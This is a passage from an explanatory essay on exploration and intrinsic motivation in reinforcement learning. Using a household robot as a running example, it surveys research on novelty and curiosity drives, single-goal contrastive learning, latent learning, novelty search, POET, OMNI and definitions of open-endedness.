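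In 135 further kinds of maze, information gain did best on average at discovering states and building an accurate model, while novelty did best at visiting states evenly. A weighted sum of the two was almost always close to the best on all three measures. This is encouraging evidence that one drive could serve general purposes, but a single program generated all the mazes, and the agents had perfect memories.

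### Why no method can win everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorem, mentioned earlier, explains why some fit is unavoidable. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), no algorithm beats any other when we average performance uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type.

Suppose a kitchen has three cupboards, each of which may or may not contain a jar, so there are eight possible kitchens. A robot can open two cupboards, and its goal is to find as many jars as possible. Whichever two it opens, it finds an average of one jar across the eight kitchens. Choosing the second cupboard based on what was in the first doesn't help, because each unopened cupboard is empty in half of the kitchens that are still possible.

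Now suppose the left and middle cupboards always match, which leaves four possible kitchens. A robot opens the left cupboard first. If it then opens the middle one after finding a jar and the right one after finding none, it finds 1.25 jars on average. If it does the reverse, it finds 0.75. The first rule is better only because it fits the way this family stores its jars.

A novelty reward depends on some regularity in the world. If the jars in a kitchen were moved at random before every look, opening one cupboard twice would be as good as opening two. Averaging over all possible goals as well doesn't give the reward an advantage, since for every job that rewards finding jars there is another that penalises it equally. Exploring first and using the knowledge for whichever job comes up doesn't help either, because in a uniform average over all possible worlds, a robot's past observations don't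 help it predict future ones.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that any method which learns only from data needs a bias, and that this bias determines where the method succeeds and fails. But the theorem doesn't settle whether the bias has to concern the goal. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) reports an objection that the theorem has little relevance to many real problems, because it requires a set of problems that includes every rearrangement of each one. In the kitchen, that would mean treating a jar of flour as just as likely to be in the oven as anywhere else. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much of their structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. For example, the assumption that jars stay where people put them is a bias about kitchens rather than about a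 goal, and it helps both a cook and a cleaner.

Other biases do concern future goals. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, treat curiosity as preparation for situations that a person may face later. In their model, the benefit of a little more experience with something is

benefit = p × e^(−h)

where p is the probability of needing to know about it and h is the amount of experience so far. Suppose the robot's experience with the toaster, the whisk and the tap is 0, 1 and 3. If it is equally likely to need each of them, the benefits are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.05, and it should start with the toaster, as a novelty drive would recommend. If the chance of needing something is proportional to past experience with it, the ratio becomes 0 : 0.37 : 0.15, and it should start with the whisk. Pure novelty-seeking is therefore best only on a particular assumption about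 what the robot will need.

Dubey and Griffiths tested the model on 298 people, who rated 40 trivia questions and could then wait ten seconds to see any answer. A short quiz with cash prizes followed. Dubey and Griffiths told some people that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and others that it would pick at random. As the model predicted, the relationship between confidence and curiosity depended on which quiz people expected.

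### Where designers add structure

Designers supply this kind of fit when they choose what the agent can sense and which features its drive uses, often without mentioning a goal. Singh and colleagues, for example, gave the bird a measure of how recently it had done something because they expected systematic exploration to help it find worms. In *GameBoyWorlds*, the agent earns reward for screens that differ from those it has stored, so the features used to compare screens determine what counts as different.

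The end of an episode can also hint at the goal, as in *Breakout*. The original RND kept counting curiosity rewards after a game ended, but the version in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) stops counting them when an episode ends, which can give an agent a reason to stay alive. Two experiments may therefore use a drive with the same name but give the agent different incentives.

Researchers also choose the environment. Singh and colleagues adjusted how quickly open boxes closed until running between two boxes produced more food than waiting beside one. Metoyer considered seven tasks and rejected four because they were too easy or too hard for simple methods. Such choices have good reasons behind them, but they make the experiment more likely to contain something a drive can exploit.

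Finally, designers keep the methods and settings that score well. Gruaz and colleagues tuned how randomly their agents acted for each combination of drive, measure and kind of maze, which required 90 settings in their main comparison. This gave every drive a fair chance, but someone using a drive in an unfamiliar building couldn't tune it beforehand. *GameBoyWorlds* also tries many settings, but it keeps the runs that earned the most reward, and in its exploration stage that reward comes from unfamiliar screens rather than success at a task.

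### What the objection leaves standing

A useful drive does reflect assumptions about the world and often about likely goals, as the critic says. But guidance by a goal has to depend on that goal, so we can test for it by changing the goal and keeping everything else the same. If the family secretly decides on cleaning instead of cooking, a robot with a fixed novelty reward will spend the month in the same way. The designers may have chosen novelty because it tends to help with many kinds of housework, but they could have done so years before this family chose a job, and the reward contains no information about which job that will be.

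Gruaz and colleagues carried out a version of this check. After 2,000 steps of exploration, they placed a reward in a randomly chosen state and measured how long each agent took to reach it. Information-seeking agents did best when they had the reward's location, and novelty-seeking agents did best when they didn't. Agents that combined the two drives came close to the best in both cases. The researchers had tuned the agents for exploration rather than for finding rewards, and no agent could have prepared for a location that hadn't yet been chosen. But the goal was always going to be reaching some place, so the test covers many goals of one kind.

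We can also define good exploration without listing any goals. Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its records are enough to imitate the other's records as accurately as we like, whichever possible world is the real one. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, anyone who later uses the imitation to make a decision can expect to lose no more than the imitation's error. This holds for every such decision, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

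However, there may be no policy that explores best for every purpose. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two unknown bits, of which the agent can read only one. Similarly, if the robot has a single test strip, it can test either the tap water or the cleaning fluid. Each test would provide information the other wouldn't, so the robot needs some way to prioritize, and knowing its job would help.

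### Goals that exploration serves badly

A month of exploration doesn't help with some goals. If the family wants the robot to stand still in the hall and hold coats, what it has learned about eggs and taps is no use. It can still do the job if it can make a new plan when it hears the goal. But if it starts from the habit of constant movement it learned while exploring, it may do worse than an untrained robot. This happened with the benchmark's robot arm when the targets were close to its starting position.

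A drive can also lead agents to neglect the one fact that a later goal requires, as when the agents with the alarm preferred playing with the display. If somebody later asks them whether the alarm will ever ring, they can't answer from its silence so far, however long it has lasted.

The most serious conflict arises when the goal covers what the robot did during the month. The family may want the kitchen exactly as they left it, or want the robot never to have touched anything unfamiliar. A curious robot will already have failed, and no later plan can repair a broken egg. The theorems about exploring first avoid this problem by assuming that the kitchen is reset after every trial. Outside a simulation, a drive to explore favours goals that tolerate some disturbance. An empowerment drive that kept the robot in the middle of the floor would have the opposite bias, and would leave it poorly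 prepared to cook.

The family could reduce the damage without choosing a job for the robot, by forbidding it to break things or take them apart. It could still learn to cook and clean, but it would have much less chance to learn to repair the toaster.

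## Learners trained on particular goals

If the robot knew from the start that it was going to cook, it would probably cook better by the end of the month than a robot that had spent the time exploring. It is less clear how much else it would have learned, or whether any of that would help if the family then asked it to clean.

### One distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), a simulated robot arm received a single example of a finished task, such as a box with its lid on. It got no reward, even for succeeding, and nobody demonstrated the task or divided it into easier steps. On every trial, the arm tried to reach the finished state. The experiments included three arm tasks and a fourth task in which a point had to get through a spiral maze.

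| Task | Average trials to first success | Random trials without any success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 600,000 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 | 600,000 |
| Push a peg into a hole | 15,895 | 600,000 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 11,724 | 400,000 |

The arm learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up, all before completing the task once. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

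When Liu and colleagues gave the same algorithm a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people, it succeeded less often on all four tasks than with a single goal, although we might expect practising on easier goals first to help. Other algorithms that pursued the single goal rarely reached it, even one that received a reward designed to guide it there. The exception was a method that proposes its own intermediate goals, which had some success in the maze.

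### Learning what leads to what

The arm learned by contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to recognise which later states follow from which actions. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The arm runs a trial, aiming for the hard goal, and stores everything that happens.
2. The algorithm picks a moment from the stored trials, along with a state that came later in the same trial. It also picks some unrelated states for comparison.
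3. It adjusts two networks so that they give the true later state a higher score than the unrelated ones.
4. It adjusts the policy to choose actions that score highly for reaching various stored states.

One network turns the current state s and action a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). The other turns a possible later state g into another such list, ψ(g). The score is what we get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

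score = φ(s, a) · ψ(g) ≈ log( chance of reaching g after taking a in s ÷ how common g is overall )

The approximation holds after enough training, and the chances give more weight to states reached sooner. If closing the gripper over a lid has a 20% chance of leading to a lifted lid, and lifted lids make up 2% of the arm's experience, the score should be about log 10, or 2.3.

The hard goal affects only how the arm behaves during trials. The rest of the training uses whatever states the arm happened to reach as goals, so the arm also learns about many other outcomes. A trial that ends with the lid on the floor is still a useful example of how to put it there. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, it did worse.

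### Why the arm explored

Before its first success, the arm had no examples of reaching the goal, so its scores for that goal should have been nearly meaningless. Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the arm explored so well, but *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers an explanation.

At the start, the networks give nearly every state a similar list of numbers, so every state resembles the goal. During training, the networks learn to distinguish the visited states from one another. Features that all these states share with the goal don't help with this, so they gradually disappear from the states' lists. Unvisited states still resemble the goal, and the policy heads for them. Once the learner reaches the goal, training has the opposite effect. The goal is now among the states that actually came after each state on the successful route, so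 training makes the lists for those states more like the goal's.

The researchers tested this by altering the lists directly. When they gave a patch of a maze the same numbers as the goal, the agent made detours to it, even on trials when it also reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided that room and took another route. A designer might be able to use this to keep a robot away from things it must not touch.

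On this account, a distant goal works much like a novelty reward, at least until the learner reaches it. In one of the experiments, the goal was a random list of numbers that matched no place in the maze, and a simplified version of the learner still explored the whole maze. But when Liu and colleagues gave their own agent an impossible goal, it seemed to head for the unreachable place and get stuck, leaving a good part of the maze unexplored. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, drop the goal and use similar representations to reward an agent for reaching states with unpredictable futures.

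However, a real goal can make the learner explore less. In an ordinary four-room maze, the single-goal learner visited 90% of the squares, compared with 82% for an RND agent that was also rewarded for reaching the goal. The researchers then let both agents move up and down as well, although the start and the goal were on the same level. The single-goal learner visited about 40% of the 1,331 possible positions, and the RND agent visited about 65%. The agents used different learning algorithms, so the goal may not account for the whole difference. Still, if something were later placed on another level, the RND agent would be more likely to have already visited that spot.

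### Whether the skills serve other goals

Liu and colleagues didn't report testing the trained arm on any other task that uses reaching, pushing and grasping, though these look like general skills. They did test it with the object up to five centimetres from its usual position along each axis, sometimes moving the object in the middle of a trial. In three of four comparisons, the arm performed better than one trained on the mixture of goals. It could therefore adapt its route to the same goal, but these tests don't show whether it could put the lid somewhere new.

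Later experiments extended the method but did not fully answer the question. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated soldiers, in battles based on the video game *StarCraft II*, with the single goal of reducing the enemy's total health to zero. They compared their method with two established algorithms that were rewarded only for winning. In one of five standard scenarios, their method won about three times as often as the better of the two, and in the other four it was the only one of the three to win at all. In one scenario, the soldiers first fled to the edge of the map, then learned to stand still and shoot, and had tried several strategies before their first win. All of these skills were for fighting, which was also what the experiments tested.

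A learner can prepare for two goals if it knows both in advance. In another experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms*, a simplified learner combined the lists for two places in the same room and learned to visit both about equally often. When it had only the right-hand goal, it always took a route that missed the other goal.

The best evidence of transfer comes from agents that trained on many goals. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze on goals at most three units from its starting point, then tested it on goals up to six units away. Networks with four layers could reach only the nearest test goal, at four units. Networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the furthest, which suggests that they had learned to join short routes together. This is generalisation to new goals, although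 every goal was a place to walk to.

Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of a network's depth from the effect of its experience. They trained deep and shallow networks on the same records, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and had explored poorly. A deeper network therefore couldn't make up for the missing experience. A robot that had never opened the toolbox would probably have the same problem if the family asked it for a screwdriver.

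Eysenbach is an author of all the papers on contrastive learning described here, so the later ones are not independent replications.

### Objects the agents passed but never sought

A robot that passed a screwdriver every day on its way to the fridge might still fail to find it when it needed one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural networks can use information that was irrelevant to their task when they encountered it. Some rats did this with food they had passed while full.

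Their agents moved through mazes of small rooms, seeing only the 5 × 5 block of squares around them. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the agents had to find 15 of them but never the other five, which they often passed on the way. An object that was never a target in one maze could be a target in another. The researchers then asked the agents to find both kinds of object. For the 15 trained targets, the agents started from new points, so they couldn't simply repeat a route.

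In one version, agents learned by trial and error from images of 3,072 mazes. In the other, they learned to imitate ideal routes through 100 smaller mazes drawn in text characters. In both, the agents reached the trained targets far more often than the other five objects. Some of their successes with those five may have come from wandering until they saw the right object.

Lampinen and colleagues had also trained the networks to reconstruct everything they saw, including objects that were of no use to them, so the networks could not simply have ignored those objects. They had to encode an object's appearance well enough to reproduce it, but nothing in their training required them to encode it in a form that would help them find the object later.

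### Knowing a code without being able to use it

In a maze, it is hard to tell whether an agent has forgotten where an object is or can't use what it remembers. Lampinen and colleagues separated these possibilities with a test based on codebooks. They made up 4,096 codes, each replacing 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. They trained a language model from scratch on the full definition of every code and many examples of encoded messages. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the messages.

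| What the model had to do with the unused symbols | Result |
|---|---|
| Recite their definitions from memory | Succeeded |
| Encode them with the definition in view | Succeeded |
| Encode them from memory | Almost always failed |

The model had learned how to encode messages and could recite the replacement for a symbol when asked for the definition, but it couldn't use that replacement when encoding a message.

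The reversal test used made-up facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The model learned 20,000 facts in one direction and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. It could state those 200 facts in the direction it had learned, and it could reverse a fact it was shown. But it almost never produced the 200 missing reversals from memory, even though it had seen the other 19,800.

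In a test with more realistic categories, however, the model did fairly well when it could rely on similar cases. For example, if it had learned that other birds had wings, it could infer that eagles did too. Its performance fell when the researchers removed most of these clues. Goal-directed training is therefore less of a handicap when the unused information follows a familiar pattern than when it is an arbitrary fact, such as which drawer holds the screwdriver.

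### Bringing back the relevant episode

Since the models could use information in their input, Lampinen and colleagues gave each one three to seven stored episodes from its training, at least one of which was relevant. They call this oracle retrieval because the researchers chose the relevant episodes for the model.

With this help, the models did very well on both the unused code symbols and the missing reversals. Irrelevant episodes didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches of data without retrieval, so the benefit came from what the episodes contained.

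Retrieval also helped the agents in the mazes, but they still reached the five untrained objects much less often than the trained targets. This was true even of the agents that learned by imitation, although every route they retrieved came from the same maze, included the object they had to reach and started at or near their current position. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that turning a memory into a long series of moves is harder than looking up a single fact. In the trial-and-error version, the current network may also have had trouble reading the stored memories because they came from earlier versions of it.

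The models also had to learn how to use retrieved episodes. Some training examples showed a fact and its reversal together, so the model could practise working out one from the other. Without those examples, retrieval raised success on the missing reversals to only about 12%. The trial-and-error agents normally looked for five objects, one after another, in the same maze, so remembering what they had passed was useful. Agents that looked for only one object failed to find the untrained objects even with retrieval.

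A household robot would have to find the right episode for itself. If the family asked for a screwdriver, the relevant recording might be from a morning when the robot opened the wrong drawer while looking for flour. The robot would need to have kept that recording and to recognise that it was relevant. Keeping whole episodes is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter, but episodes take up far more memory than a policy for one job.

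These experiments show that a network can learn to pursue some goals well and still be unable to use what it saw along the way to pursue others. No agent in the study explored without a goal, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would have solved the problem. A novelty-driven agent might pass the screwdriver just as often and have just as much trouble finding it again. The agents also didn't use their predictions to plan, whereas the pretrained learners with world models did when they adapted to new tasks.

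### Learning about every goal at once

If the designers can list the possible goals, a more direct solution is for the agent to learn about every goal on the list from each step it takes. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) train such an agent in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. They give the example of someone who passes the dentist while walking to the supermarket, and so also learns how to reach the dentist.

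An ordinary network takes the goal as an input, so it has to process each step again for every goal. Matthews and colleagues built a network that estimates the value of every action for all goals at once. With 512 goals in a version of *Craftax*, this slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one goal at a time. Processing the goals separately would have been 264 times slower than their method.

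The agent did better than standard methods on the full list, especially on the hard goals, but worse on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute the worse results to the network's limited capacity, since it has to produce an answer for every goal even when the agent needs only one. They got better results by adding a second network that focuses on the current goal. The first network could learn from accidental successes, and the second could refine what the first had learned once the agent began to pursue that goal deliberately.

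In Lampinen's mazes, a similar agent could presumably learn the way to all 20 objects while looking for only 15. But its designers would have to include the other five in its list of goals and provide a way to recognise success at each. If they left out the screwdriver, for example, the agent could pass it repeatedly without learning how to fetch it.

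## Systems that invent their own tasks

In open-ended learning, a system keeps generating new tasks, with no fixed final one. A robot that did this could make up for designers who forgot to put the screwdriver on its list. Some of this research grew out of a suspicion that aiming at a distant goal is a poor way to reach it, because the steps that lead there often don't look like progress.

### A maze that punishes progress

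Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this suspicion with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had a small neural network as its controller, sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass pointing to the exit. A program tried out many controllers, kept those with the highest scores and made altered copies of them, in imitation of evolution. In one version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more for finishing somewhere unusual:

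novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots

The other robots included the current ones and an archive of earlier ones that had also finished somewhere unusual. The program checked for the exit only to determine when to stop.

The harder maze had dead ends that led towards the exit, while the real route passed through places further from it. A robot scored on closeness to the exit does well at the end of a dead end, and a small change that sends it back towards the real route lowers its score. In novelty search, a robot soon gets no credit for finishing in the dead end, because other robots have already finished there.

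| How the program scored robots | Easier maze | Harder maze | Harder maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |

Even in the easier maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal took about three times as many trials as novelty search. This advantage disappeared when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls, which let the robots leave the maze. Novelty search then succeeded five times and scoring by closeness twice, a difference that is not statistically significant. A robot could now keep scoring as novel by wandering through the empty space outside in slightly different directions, without learning to get round a wall.

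Novelty search also depends on what the designer counts as different. Describing a robot by where it finishes makes sense if it has to reach a place, so this is another drive that reflects a guess about likely goals. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 points along each robot's route did no noticeable harm to the search.

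Straight-line distance failed as a measure of progress in the harder maze. A robot with a map could have found its way out by measuring distance along the corridors instead. But a beginner has no map, and for an ambitious goal, nobody may know the intermediate steps. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible reward for progress can be worse than ignoring the goal, at least in a world small enough for novelty to run out.

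### Obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

Novelty search leaves the maze as it is. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described an algorithm that changes the environment as well. Its learners were simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, defined each course. POET began with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeated three operations:

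1. It made altered copies of courses whose walkers were already doing well. It rejected copies that were too hard or too easy for the current walkers, and gave priority to those least like earlier courses.
2. It trained each walker on its own course.
3. It tried walkers on one another's courses, and replaced a course's walker whenever another did better.

A walker solved a course if it reached the far end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on each of five courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training algorithm. The best score from five attempts at each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The walkers typically went as far as a difficult obstacle and stopped moving, because they lost 100 points if they fell over.

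Wang and colleagues then tried training new walkers on gradually harder courses, starting on flat ground and ending with a target course. This often worked for targets at the easiest of three difficulty levels, but it failed at the two higher levels. When they stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it solved no course at the highest level.

One of these moves shows why they helped. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. POET put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET later moved this walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. A designer who wanted a fast walker on flat ground would have had little reason to train it on stumps first.

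The comparison favours POET, because all the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee success on a target chosen in advance. They also gave the gradual method only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to each target, although POET was training walkers on up to 20 courses at once. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a successor, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

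POET invented the courses, but its designers wrote the reward, which was always for moving forward efficiently without falling. POET is therefore evidence that a learner may need detours nobody would have planned, but it provides little evidence about how to choose between walking and some other activity.

### Countless ways to move a spoon

A kitchen offers far more tasks than an obstacle course. A robot that has learned to move one spoon can learn to move two, then three, then three in a different order. Rewarding learning progress steers it away from tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but every new arrangement of spoons may still offer a little progress, so the robot can keep practising trivial variations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that this problem remains however well a system measures what its agent can learn. They propose asking a language model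 which tasks are interesting, because it has been trained on a vast amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

OMNI chooses what the agent practises as follows:

1. It regularly tests the agent and gives each task a weight based on how much the success rate has recently changed. A fall counts as well as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. It tells the language model which tasks the agent does well and asks which of the others are interesting, after showing it some examples of such choices.
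3. It multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001 and converts all the weights into probabilities.

Suppose the robot is making equal progress on ten tasks, opening the fridge and nine arrangements of spoons. Learning progress alone would give the fridge 10% of the practice. If the language model labels the spoon tasks boring, each has 0.001 times the weight of the fridge task, so the fridge gets 1/(1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99%, of the practice.

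Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in a version of *Crafter* without the need to survive. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. The second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of written instruction. The third used a simulated 3D kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The language model GPT-4 invented the kitchen tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

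| Tasks learned (median of ten runs) | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crafter*, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| *Crafter*, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

The *Crafter* results are the most convincing. The OMNI agent learned about 68 of the boring tasks, compared with about 46 for the agent that followed learning progress alone, even though OMNI steered practice away from them. An agent that can gather wood to make a table can presumably also gather three pieces when asked. Using the language model to choose tasks therefore helped the agent learn even the tasks the model had rated as boring.

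The kitchen comparison is weaker. Without the language model, new tasks were random combinations of conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most were too hard for the agent. GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents only on tasks that had already come up in training, so the agents that learned 13 tasks and those that learned two were probably tested on different sets of tasks.

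### Where the ranking comes from

Zhang and colleagues themselves decided which tasks in *Crafter* were boring. When they replaced the language model with a judge that applied their classification, the agent did about equally well. The model had therefore reproduced the researchers' view of a distinction that most people would find obvious.

OMNI doesn't need the eventual goal, since the language model would rank tasks the same way whatever job the family had in mind. But the agent learned much more with this ranking than with learning progress alone, and far more than with no ranking. This supports the premise that a learner needs to rank its options, and adds to the evidence that the ranking can come from something other than the eventual goal. Because the language model learned its preferences from people, many of whom cook and clean, the result doesn't show that a learner can do without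 human priorities.

To test whether language models share people's tastes, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting a set of school-competition maths problems was. The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in the people's average ratings, while one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's. On average, some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but most models failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. The reasoning models also gave high ratings for interest almost exactly when they gave high ratings for difficulty, which was much less true of people. A system that relied on these models to choose its tasks might spend too much time on difficult ones.

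Language models may also behave differently from people when they choose their own tasks. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. Some recipes contained clues to others, and players earned nothing for learning them. People gradually explored and learned, each in their own way. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had already worked out or did surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason first, or to answer as the student participants would, helped only a little.

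The experiment undermines the assumption that a model trained on human writing will automatically choose goals as people do. It doesn't show that OMNI's filter fails, because it tested mostly models from 2025, and choosing one's own next move is different from judging tasks for another learner. Zhang and colleagues expected a different problem, that a system which trains itself to propose tasks the language model calls interesting may end up with tasks that merely sound interesting. They suggest correcting the language model with further human feedback.

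### Open-ended according to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the judge part of the definition. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer tries to predict each product from earlier ones, and ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t. The two conditions are:

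- **Novel:** for any t and any later product T, there is a still later product T′ with a larger expected ℓ(t, T′).
- **Learnable:** for any product T, the expected ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases towards T.

Suppose the robot invents a dish every week, and the family tries to predict what it will be like.

| What the family has seen | Error for week 4 | Error for week 8 | Error for week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
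| Weeks 1–3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Weeks 1–7 | | 4 | 6 |
| Weeks 1–11 | | | 3 |

The errors rise from left to right along each row, so the dishes are novel, and they fall from top to bottom in each column, so the dishes are learnable. If this continued indefinitely, the robot would be open-ended for the family. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because once the family knows the odds, later noise is no harder to predict than earlier noise. If someone kept switching the television to unrelated channels, it would fail the learnability condition, because watching the old channels would not help the family predict the next one.

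Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but for a student of aerospace engineering the system is open-ended. The answer also depends on how the observer measures error, since that determines which features matter. If the family's measure includes the exact position of every spoon, a robot that produces ever more elaborate arrangements of spoons could qualify. The definition therefore leaves OMNI's problem unsolved, because someone still has to choose what to measure.

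Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers because they want systems that produce things of value to individuals and society. This is reasonable, but the definition permits any observer. It also gives the observer a single measure, whereas Mishra and colleagues found that people differ widely in what interests them, so a cook and a cleaner watching the same robot could disagree about whether it was still producing anything new.

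### Goals the learner sets for itself

Recent work has tried to reduce the need for an outside judge. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* trains an agent in grid worlds on goals that the system finds itself. One policy searches for situations that would be hard for the agent to bring about, and a separate network predicts how hard each would be. The system then picks a goal with a predicted success rate between 10% and 90%. The agent gets several attempts at a goal, and the system measures difficulty by the later ones, after the agent has had a chance to learn.

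The tests used combinations of goals and rules that the agent hadn't seen, and it had to discover each goal from the rewards. Within 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as either an agent acting at random or one pretrained to have distinguishable skills. However, on two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after it had time to adapt.

The designer still had to decide what could be a goal. In one version, a goal was a count of each kind of object in the world. In the other, it was an exact layout, including the agent's own position. The average rewards in some further tests were very different:

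| Test | Trained on object counts | Trained on exact layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Reach a square in a large empty room | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The last difference is uncertain because there were only four runs and they varied a lot. It would make sense, though, because walking across an empty room changes the agent's position but not the number of objects. Neither version refers to doors or destinations, yet the choice between them largely determined whether the agent could unlock a door. An agent that sets its own goals can thus spare people from choosing every exercise, but this experiment doesn't show that people no longer need to decide what sort of thing is worth practising. The paper suggests using models trained on images and language to bring the goals closer to tasks that matter to people.

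### Interesting because there is more to find

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, propose a standard of interestingness that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. A learner looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces everything it has observed. With more computation, it may discover a pattern that makes the program shorter, which they call compression progress. Something is interesting if studying it is likely to lead to more compression progress. In principle, this standard handles the spoon example, because a robot that already has a compact description of moving five spoons would gain almost nothing from moving six.

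The learner has to decide what to study before it knows what it will find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore asked whether past progress predicts future progress. They proved that, under two broad assumptions about which data are likely, the chance of another improvement is roughly

2^(−s)

where s is how far the search has gone since the last improvement, measured in bits of added model complexity. This leaves out a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits without an improvement reduce the chance about a thousandfold, while the number and size of earlier improvements hardly matter. OMNI's measure of learning progress, by contrast, favours the tasks with the largest recent changes. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a program can produce quickly, the learner should expect almost no further progress at all.

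The proofs involve running times far longer than any real computer could manage, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, more than two billion programs in all. Recent progress again predicted further progress. But these experiments included no agent that chose tasks or learned skills, so they don't show whether the rule would work better than a language model's advice in *Crafter* or a kitchen.

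Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but doubt how far it can go. What helps a person learn next may not help a machine with different knowledge and a different way of learning, and human intuition may be a poor guide to subjects that people haven't explored. These doubts are a good reason to want a measure based on the learner's own progress, but such a measure estimates how much there is to learn, not whether anyone will need it. They mention the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure that seems to offer new patterns at every level of detail. A robot that followed their standard perfectly could spend the whole month studying it instead of learning a useful skill such as boiling an egg.

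In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) argue that the best route to general ability is to remove human assumptions and let an agent learn from a world far more complex than itself. They use smartphone apps as that world and have built software for training agents in it. So far, they only have a plan for removing human assumptions from choosing tasks, checking results and managing memory.

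## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Most of the machines described so far started with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model starts with human assumptions about almost everything. Developers train it to predict each word, or piece of a word, in a text from what comes before. The penalty for each prediction is the model's surprise, defined as −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what came next.

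If a recipe reads "boil the water, then add the pasta", a model that gave "pasta" a probability of 1/2 gets a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/16 gets a penalty of 4 bits. Training lowers the average penalty over a huge amount of text, and a model can't get it very low without learning a lot about cooking, plumbing, law and whatever else people write about.

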